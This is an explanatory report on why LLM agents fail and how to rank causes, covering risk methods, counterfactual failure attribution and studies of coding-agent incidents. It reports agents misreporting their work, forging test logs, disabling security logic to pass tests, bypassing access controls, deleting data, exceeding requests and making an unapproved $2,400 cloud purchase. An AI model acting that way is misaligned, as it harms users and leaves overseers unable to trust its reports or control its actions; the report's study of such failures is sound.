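# Which failure factors cause real breakdowns in LLM-based agents, and how to rank them

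## LLM agents and the five suspected causes of failure

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as generating text. The model picks an action, such as a database search or a payment, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, repeating this loop until it stops. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

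Programming is the biggest single use of agents in 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent tool calls on Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An Anthropic usage study, covering about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026, reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Other fields are some way behind. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites a survey that put service operations, the business function closest to customer support, at 9 per cent, after IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

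LLM agents break down, sometimes expensively, and people usually blame five causes: random outputs, hallucination, neglect of instructions, sycophancy and overconfidence. Whether these factors cause the breakdowns is an empirical question, but it is hard to frame properly without knowing where in the agent's loop each one could cause a failure. A very small task is enough to illustrate this.

### One refund, step by step

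Researchers like to test LLM agents on customer service tasks, such as a request to refund an unsatisfactory water bottle. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a mock shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where agents handle returns and exchanges under a written policy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar support agent, which must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation.

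The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, assembles a prompt that contains the shop's rules, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, and the customer's message, in that order. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it works much the same way for a refund. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the roles are ranked, with system and developer text above anything the user writes. So the shop's rules are meant to outweigh the customer's wishes.

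The model generates text from this prompt in small units called tokens. The output is either a message to the customer or a request for a tool call, which is also text and consists of a tool's name and some arguments. The model can access the shop's database only through these requests. The scaffold executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. For the refund, the first calls might verify the customer's identity and look up her order, returning a record with a delivered water bottle, a price and a credit card. The model then generates a message requesting her confirmation. Once she confirms, it generates a return request with an order number, an item number and a payment method, and the tool changes the database. The loop ends when the model writes that $54.04 is on its way and requests no further tool calls.

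A refund takes a handful of calls, but Bolin points out that a coding agent could make hundreds in a single turn, and the prompt grows with each one. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can use in one pass. When the conversation gets close to that limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in and continuing from there. If the stand-in omits a rule, that rule is no longer in the model's context.

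The trajectory is the full record of a run, including all its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent ends a run by telling a customer "your refund is on its way", that message is part of the trajectory, but the refund is part of the outcome only if it is in the shop's database. Nothing in the basic loop compares the two. The model generates that sentence by the same process as any other, and the loop stops when the model makes no more tool calls, whether or not the refund was issued.

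This is also why a wrong action tends to do more harm than a wrong answer. If a chatbot misstates the shop's return policy, the customer can still check it before relying on it, though many won't. If an agent pays the wrong sum, the payment has happened by the time anyone reads about it. Wrong answers do harm too, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues emphasize whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A programmer can catch mistakes by reading an agent's code before accepting it, but nobody checks an unattended customer-service agent's actions first. When they ran 15 models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model.

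Mistakes inside the loop can also cause further mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a hallucination that turns into an incorrect tool call and then influences later steps. This happens because the prompt keeps growing. Once it contains a wrong order number, the model reads that number as part of the history on every later pass. The severity of the result depends on other factors, such as whether anyone can reverse it.

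### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

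Suppose the model writes an item number that isn't in the customer's order. This is an error, but it hasn't yet caused any harm. A well-built tool, such as the exchange tool in τ-bench's shop, rejects the number. The model then looks it up again, and the customer gets her $54.04 without learning of the mistake. Many errors are corrected like this within the system. But if the wrong number belongs to a more expensive item in the same order, the tool accepts it and the shop pays out too much, so the same kind of error becomes a failure.

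Some rules have no such check. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but no code enforces this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's score can also miss the violation. An agent that returned the right bottle without asking would pass, because the score is based only on whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent's replies contain the required information.

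Avižienis and colleagues also call a fault dormant until it produces an error. Model tendencies fit this description. A model that gives way under pressure will process polite and honest refund requests correctly, and the weakness shows up only when a customer pressures it.

When a customer's money never arrives, the cause may be a failed tool call. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes a case like this with three possible origins. The model may have invented an argument, such as the order number. The request may have been correct but the payment service was down. Or the service may have returned a garbled reply that the agent had no check to catch, in which case both the agent and the service are at fault. The customer sees the same failure each time, but the repairs have little in common, and rewriting the prompt will not fix an outage.

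An investigator can tell these cases apart only from the trajectory and the system logs, and even those leave room for argument. "Adjudged" is the right word in that old definition because identifying a fault takes judgment. An investigator who finds an invented order number could reasonably blame the invention itself, the training that left the model prone to it, or the decision to ship a payment tool that doesn't check its inputs. Much of the disagreement over why agents fail is probably about how far back to trace the cause.

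### The five factors

Random variation means differences between runs of the same agent on the same task. A model normally picks each token partly by chance, so one run of the refund may look up the order before paying, while another goes straight to the payment tool with a guess. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero wherever a model allowed it, but agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. They attribute the remaining variation to sources such as arithmetic rounding and changing server load.

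An agent hallucinates when it states or acts on something false that neither its input nor its environment supports. In the refund example, it might invent an order number that appears nowhere in the shop's records, or a 60-day return window that the policy doesn't contain. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, made an average of 0.46 calls per retail task with customer, product, order or item numbers that did not exist.

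Researchers use "hallucination" to mean very different things. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as confident incorrectness. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses a much broader definition that covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. Under that definition, nearly every mistake that starts inside the agent is a hallucination, so hallucination would top any ranking whatever the evidence. The narrower definition, confident incorrectness, is the useful one for comparing causes.

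Instruction neglect is failing to follow a clear instruction that the agent received. The shop in τ-bench allows one return or exchange per order, so its policy tells the agent to collect all the items for an exchange before calling the tool. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that exchanged one item immediately, which prevented the customer from exchanging the second. A refund for two items could go wrong in the same way. Many instructions apply only under a condition ("above $100, hand over to a human"), so the model must first work out whether the condition holds. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instruction following in agent settings, reports such conditional constraints in about 42.6% of real-world applications.

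*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines a violation as existing if there is at least one instruction *i* and one final output *n* such that *n* does not satisfy *i*. This definition is clear, but it covers only final outputs, so it could miss an agent that skipped the identity check and then wrote a flawless closing message. The words "did receive" also matter, because if compaction dropped the rule halfway through, the fault lies with the scaffold.

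Sycophancy is putting agreement with the user, or pleasing them, ahead of the truth or the task. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards the user, and a worse judgment as a result. For example, suppose the agent has correctly refunded $54.04, the customer insists that the bottle cost $84, and the agent pays the difference even though the order record is in its prompt. This meets all three conditions. If the customer had sent a genuine receipt for $84, the third condition would not be met, and paying the difference would be good service.

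In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that its replies agreed with them too readily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this episode as its starting point. Research has also mostly evaluated replies. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) objects that earlier studies stop before any tool call that follows, and it instead scores the agent's actions and the harm they leave behind. That is clearly the better measure for a refund, because the shop loses $30 if the agent issues a second payment but nothing if it only apologizes.

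An agent is overconfident when it assigns a higher probability of success than its success rate justifies. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after their tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. In the refund example, the payment tool might return "pending", and the agent might be so confident the refund will succeed that it neither checks again nor calls in a human.

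The five suspected causes don't cover everything that can go wrong on the model's side. The model may also lack skill at the task, which is an alternative explanation to all five. In one τ-bench example, a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. The agent doesn't invent anything, and the customer doesn't pressure it, but it fails to work out which lamp in the shop's complicated inventory fits the request.

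The five also differ in kind. Random variation is largely a property of sampling, and a bad run still fails through a particular mistake, which usually has another name. Hallucination is false content, closer to what engineers call an error (an incorrect state) than to a fault (the cause of one). Instruction neglect is a failure to follow instructions, which can have many causes. Sycophancy is a social bias, so it partly explains why the output went wrong. Overconfidence is an agent's misjudgment of itself. It cannot send money to the wrong place, but it can stop the agent from noticing that this has happened.

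The labels overlap, even in a single refund request. For example, a customer might insist that her bottle came last week when the record shows it came last year. The agent gives in, enters last week's date in the refund form, ignores the rule on late returns and confidently reports that everything is in order. On another run, it might have refused. An annotator choosing one label for the first run could justify any of the five.

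## How severity and cause are judged

Ranking the five factors requires judging how much harm each failure did and, separately, what caused it. Errors that the refund tool rejects cost the shop nothing even if they happen daily, but an agent that ignores a rule once a year might lose the shop thousands of dollars. Engineers have debated for decades how to weigh frequency against harm, and much of that debate applies to agents.

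### Risk as probability and consequence

The usual formula for risk is probability times consequence. If 2% of an agent's refunds go wrong and each wrong refund costs the shop $30 on average, the expected loss is 60 cents per refund. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, express the risk from an agent as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on the same formula, which they credit to a classic 1981 paper.

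Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the formula misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a common nuisance as equal. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-4 chance of losing $20 both have an expected loss of $5, but only the $5,000 loss is likely to hurt a small shop.

Kaplan and Garrick instead define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. An analyst can sort these by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst scenario down to get a curve, which shows the probability of losing at least any given amount. The expected loss is the mean of that curve, and Kaplan and Garrick argue that a single number can't replace the curve.

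The distinction matters for agents because their failures vary so much in severity. Pan and colleagues describe this severity as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic, so the average loss depends largely on events that a short test will probably miss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

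### Severity scales

Incident reports often give no dollar figure for the damage, so researchers may grade severity on a scale instead. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, graded 547 incidents that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. They used a five-point scale inspired by CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
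| 5 (critical) | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4 (high) | Severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work | Making up a version history to hide errors |
| 3 (medium) | Silent degradation | Disabling security logic to get past failing tests |
| 2 (low) | Code that is harder to maintain | Rewriting code for no good reason |
| 1 (negligible) | No immediate effect on operations | Trivial matters of style |

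One of the critical incidents began when a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a small development dataset of 35 megabytes. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated several other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when the setup should have cost about $30.

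Al Hasan and Biswas give this incident a 5, the same score as the 3,000 deleted lines. That score is debatable because the harm built up month by month rather than immediately, and $2,400 is a serious loss for a student but a trivial one for a bank. The scale also combines damage with the effort of repair, so two incidents can get a 4 for different reasons. It works well enough for sorting incidents into rough groups, which is what Al Hasan and Biswas mostly use it for, but doing arithmetic with the scores causes problems.

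### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method that does this arithmetic. The analyst lists every way a system could fail and scores each one on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed). *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* gives the traditional formula, which multiplies the three scores, each from 1 to 10, to get a risk priority number. The failure with the highest number is the most urgent.

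Including detection makes sense, especially for agents, because a mistake that nobody notices usually does more harm. But *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a critique of the method, points out that all three scores are ordinal, which means that they give only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 needn't be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

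A made-up case shows how this can spoil a ranking. Suppose an analyst scores hallucination 3 for severity and 6 for occurrence, and sycophancy 5 for severity and 3 for occurrence. Their detection scores are equal, so severity times occurrence decides the ranking, and hallucination leads 18 to 15. If the analyst then renumbers the severity scale so that the old 5 becomes a 7, sycophancy leads 21 to 18, even though the order of the severity grades and the failures themselves haven't changed.

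Very different risks can also get the same score. A catastrophic failure that almost never happens (severity 10, occurrence 1, detection 4) scores 40, and so does a minor one that happens all the time (severity 2, occurrence 10, detection 2).

Newer scores have the same weakness if they turn grades into numbers. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low ones, a ratio they chose rather than measured. Pan and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of FMEA for AI systems, which has no scores to multiply. Their table lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for failures such as hallucination, miscalibration and tool faults, and it works well as a checklist.

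Anyone who wants to multiply can use real units, such as dollars per failure and failures per 1,000 tasks, because $40 is twice $20. Detection can then be included as the share of failures caught, along with the cost of a caught failure and of a missed one. Some harms, such as a breach of privacy, don't convert easily into money, but Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage side by side, so an analyst can keep those in a separate column.

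Rates need a denominator, which is the weakest part of the data on agents. Pan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in California, whose operators report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by counts per mile. For an agent, the equivalent of miles would be task-hours or tool calls, but Pan and colleagues note that people rarely record them.

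### A worked example

The figures in this example are also made up. An agent handles 1,000 tasks, and three factors each cause some of its failures.

| Factor | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Cost per failure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $20 | $800 |
| B | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| C | 20 | $10 if someone catches it (10 cases), $500 if nobody does (10 cases) | $5,100 |

Ranked by number of failures, the order is A, C, B. Ranked by average cost per failure, it is B at $5,000, C at $255 and A at $20. Ranked by total cost, C is first, B is slightly lower and A is much lower. The right ranking depends on the organization's priorities. A support team that wants fewer complaints should start with A, a shop that couldn't survive a $5,000 loss should start with B, and a large company that can absorb any of these losses should use total cost and start with C.

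Kaplan and Garrick's curve contains all of this information. If no task fails twice, 61 tasks in 1,000 lose at least $10, 51 lose at least $20, 11 lose at least $500, and 1 loses $5,000.

The $100 gap between B and C means very little. If B occurs in one task in 1,000 on average, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and would estimate its cost at zero. A tester who saw it twice would estimate the cost at $10,000. In most such tests, A would occur about 40 times. So a benchmark with a few hundred tasks can measure a factor like A quite well but provides almost no information about B.

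C's rank depends on how many of its failures someone catches. The ten missed failures account for $5,000 of its $5,100 cost. The same 20 failures would cost $200 if someone caught them all, putting C last, and $10,000 if nobody caught any, putting it first by a wide margin.

### The counterfactual test for cause

The standard test for a cause is counterfactual. It asks whether the failure would still have happened if this factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose an agent invents an order number and a refund is sent to the wrong place. If the invented number caused the failure, supplying the right number should produce a correct refund. If the refund is still sent to the wrong place, the hallucination didn't cause this failure.

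A single re-run without a suspected factor can't show that the factor caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on the second attempt anyway. An experimenter has to compare failure rates with and without the factor. If 30 runs in 100 fail when a customer keeps insisting on the wrong price, and 10 in 100 fail when the same customer mentions it only once, the insistence accounts for about 20 of the 30 failures, because the other 10 would have happened without it.

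Some factors are much easier to remove than others. An experimenter can delete the customer's insistence from the conversation, or repeat a rule just before the agent needs it. But nobody can remove hallucination from a model and leave its knowledge intact, so the experimenter has to correct false statements one at a time. Overconfidence is probably the hardest to isolate, because a change that makes an agent less confident may also change how it works.

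*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) collects some examples of tests that isolate a single cause. In one, Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Only the apparent source had changed, so it caused the increase.

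Correcting an error while keeping everything else the same can mislead when an agent has already acted on that error. Suppose an agent believes something false and changes the database as a result. If the experimenter corrects only the transcript, the agent continues with a correct transcript and a damaged database, a combination that would never occur naturally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp solve this by going back to a point before the mistake, or by correcting both the transcript and the database.

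Most studies of agent failures don't run this test. Often, a person or a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such labels can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. They cite a finding from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". If an agent skips its checks in most runs, most transcripts of failed runs will contain a skipped check, whether or not it made a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure. One model found a single paper that restored a working state in the middle of a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

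### Initiating, enabling and masking factors

A failure can have several causes that all pass the counterfactual test. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation and treat an incident as the end of a chain. System factors, such as training and scaffolding, and contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools, lead to what they call cognitive errors. These errors, such as misunderstanding a request, are closest to the harm. In their example, a support agent normally bases its advice on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. Someone who saw only the reply would probably blame the model.

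Factors can also play different roles in a failure. An initiating factor starts an error, an enabling factor lets the error do harm, and a masking factor hides it. The Azure bill involved all three. The error started when the agent chose an expensive database without checking the price. It cost money because the agent had access to a paid account and nobody approved the purchase. The cost then stayed hidden for six months because there was no warning. If the developer had noticed after one month, the loss would have been about $400.

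This distinction affects how the five suspected factors rank. A ranking based only on how errors begin would put overconfidence near the bottom by definition, even if unnoticed errors caused most of the damage.

The counterfactual test also explains why shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a refund goes wrong because the model picks the wrong item number and the tool doesn't check it. Either the correct number or a check in the tool would have prevented the failure, so each factor is responsible for 100% of the loss, which makes 200% in total. Factor C in the worked example is similar. Eliminating its errors would save $5,100 and catching all of them would save $4,900, but doing both would save only $5,100, not the combined $10,000.

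The total can also be less than 100%. If an agent has lost the rule about late returns and the customer is also pressing it to break that rule, either factor alone might be enough to produce the bad refund. Removing just one would then change nothing, so both would receive 0% of the blame.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame among steps so that the shares add up to the total effect. It uses Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. On a synthetic model with a known answer, where two steps interacted to produce the outcome, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. This split is fair, but it is a poor guide to repairs, because when a failure needs two steps together, fixing either one prevents the whole failure rather than half of it.

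### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

Research on automated failure attribution mostly addresses the narrower question of where in a run the decisive mistake occurred. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a step as decisive if correcting its action would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition assumes that the later steps would then be correct, but a real agent might still get them wrong.

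The definition is counterfactual, but the labels come from three experts who read the logs and judged which step fit it. This took them about 84 hours in total. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion. The best automatic method matched their choice of agent 53.5% of the time and their choice of step only 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do much better, but they still miss the annotated step about half the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 126 of the Who&When failures. GPT-5.5 found the annotated step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% over repeated runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports scores between 50% and 53% for four models on 68 agent failures from another dataset.

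High scores on such tests can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, matches the labeled step 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined.

They then replayed 596 failed runs on τ-bench to look for decisive steps. A step counted as decisive if it changed the database so that the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, so no single action had ruined the run, and the label at the end was only a convention. The agents in this study were weak, with only 64 successes in 660 runs, and stronger ones may give up less often. Still, this result is a serious problem for any method that assumes every failure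 has one decisive mistake.

Judges who read transcripts also seem to blame the model too much, which could hide failures caused by tools and infrastructure. A tool call can go wrong after the model has written it, in the software that carries it to the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compares several attribution methods with human labels for 102 failures, 56 of which arose in that software. A language model that read each log in one go blamed the agent's model for 97 failures, so at least 51 of those verdicts must have been wrong. The paper's own protocol, designed to detect faults in that software, agreed with the human labels much better, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

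One way to be sure of a failure's cause is to inject the error deliberately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 labels from runs with one injected error. However, injected errors may not resemble natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, a method called Probe beat the model DeepSeek V4 Pro only when injected failures made up more than 63% of the weight in the test.

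Replaying natural failures with a correction gives better evidence. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The study collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. A second model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this process five times.

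The score is the success rate after this correction minus the success rate after a placebo, in which the program replays the agent's original action at the same step. The placebo is needed because agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the program restarted runs from a random step and corrected nothing. Without it, recoveries like these would have counted as successes of the diagnosis.

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

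In one case, the agent's success rate varied with the correction each model proposed. The agent had handled a claim for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Three models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in one to three attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and all five attempts failed. When the agent kept its original action at that step, it succeeded in three of five attempts.

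Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original cause. For example, a good email near the end might rescue a run that had gone wrong much earlier. The diagnoses are also unstable. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna twice on the same failures, its diagnoses matched on the step only 74% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* also leaves out most failures that random variation would explain. It includes a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered on replay. That is reasonable for a test of diagnosis, but it means the paper can't be used as evidence that random variation is unimportant.

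Replay also has to be exact. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator that decides when a tool fails, and the differences disappeared once it was included. The final results were the same in every case, so checking only those would not have revealed the error. Canale and Soulis use a deterministic environment to avoid this problem, and their program checks that every earlier observation is identical before it changes anything.

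Given these studies, a label from a transcript is a reasonable hypothesis about a cause, but it is probably biased towards blaming the model and steps near the end of the run. An intervention with a placebo is much stronger evidence, but so far this evidence comes mostly from simulated environments. It also usually identifies a step rather than a factor, so someone still has to decide whether the bad action at step 43 was a hallucination or a neglected instruction.

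### Whether a general ranking makes sense

Severity depends on the deployment, so a skeptic could say that a general ranking of failure factors is meaningless. A made-up order number is harmless in an agent that can only read records, but expensive in one that can pay out money. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim is valid only within a stated operating envelope, which covers factors such as the intended users, inputs and tools. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that different deployments may call for different weights.

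The skeptic is right about costs, but a ranking can stay the same despite large errors in them, and we can calculate how large. In the worked example, A overtakes C in total cost only if each A failure costs more than $127.50, over six times the original $20. B overtakes C if its one failure costs $101 more. So it is fairly safe to rank A below C for a wide range of deployments, but B and C are better reported as a tie.

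Frequencies are a harder problem because they also change with the deployment. In Naagarajan and Streif's replays, the share of failures with a verifiable decisive step was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks, although both came from the same benchmark. A factor that is rare in one kind of work could easily be common in another.

This means that failure factors can be ranked for a stated kind of deployment, such as agents that can change live systems with little human review, but not for all agents at once. Someone with a different deployment can keep the parts that still apply, such as whether a factor starts errors or hides them, and substitute their own rates and costs. For the Azure developer, even a rough guess at the cost of an unapproved purchase would have justified a spending limit.

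## What records of deployed agents show

Ranking failure factors for a given kind of deployment requires failure rates from that deployment, and very few organizations publish them. Researchers therefore rely on public records, mostly bug reports, news stories and chat logs that programmers share. These sources give very different impressions of how dangerous agents are. In one study, 0.07% of breakdowns did damage that was hard to reverse, while in another, about 60% of failures were of high or critical severity. Most of that gap comes from how each study collected its failures.

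### What programmers complain about

The largest study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analyzed chat logs from 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents. The sessions came from 1,639 software projects and ran from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest in a terminal, where programmers tend to give larger tasks to agents such as Claude Code.

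Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the programmer pushed back, for example by correcting the agent or repeating an instruction. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates, then made a second pass to reject those the log didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine breakdowns. GPT-5.4 also labeled what went wrong in each episode. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the label percentages add up to more than 100.

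| What went wrong | All (%) | Editor (%) | Terminal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
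| Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

A constraint here is a rule the programmer stated. In one episode, the programmer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Misreporting mostly means claiming success too early. One programmer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The programmer's next message contained an error about a missing database column.

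Al Hasan and Biswas, who gave the $2,400 Azure bill a severity of 5, worked from bug reports instead. They collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. The most common types are listed below, and again an incident can have several.

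| Failure type | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation, such as deleting files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming an action that never happened | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
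| Leaking secrets | 44 | 8.0% |
| Writing insecure code | 41 | 7.5% |

One report combines several of these. A programmer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely claimed to have undone the change, which hid the failure for a while. It had also added a software library without checking that it worked on the hosting platform, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

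Broken constraints rank first in both studies, at about 40%, even though the studies collected their data in very different ways. This is good evidence that agents often neglect instructions in coding work. But both methods detect broken constraints more readily than other failures. A programmer who has just typed "don't touch this file" will notice if the agent edits it, and will probably complain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs capture broken constraints more completely than small bugs that a programmer fixes without comment.

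Sycophancy, by contrast, never enters the data, because a programmer has no reason to push back when an agent goes along with their bad idea. Tang and colleagues have no label for it. Overconfidence appears only indirectly, through false or premature claims of success, because neither study measured how confident the agents were.

### The causes that annotators chose

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 assign one or two causes to each episode.

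| Cause | All (%) | Editor (%) | Terminal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clearly received instruction | 36.49 | 29.96 | 48.50 |
| Cannot determine | 26.85 | 28.97 | 22.94 |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36 | 17.65 | 11.15 |
| Acted before gathering enough information | 11.11 | 11.94 | 9.58 |
| Expanded the scope of the task | 9.47 | 10.65 | 7.29 |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
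| Let a default habit override a constraint | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.10 |

Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of constraint violations to the top cause, which is instruction neglect under another name. This doesn't explain much, since breaking a rule already means failing to follow it. The category also covers cases where no more specific cause fits.

In one of the worst episodes, a programmer wanted passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration of a cloud user database in ways that would delete and recreate the database. The programmer said this destroyed existing user data. The episode counts as a constraint violation caused by a failure to follow instructions, but that label fits loosely. Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible, so the programmer may never have stated it in advance. It seems more likely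 that the agent used bad judgment than that it ignored an instruction.

GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause for more than a quarter of episodes. The share is close to half for faulty code and for misreported work, because the explanation is often in files or command output that the chat log doesn't contain. Even when the log contains enough information, people disagree about the cause. Two experts who labeled the same 100 episodes chose the same causes for 65 of them, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels for 72. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but instruction-following failures probably lead the other named causes by too much for labeling errors to explain.

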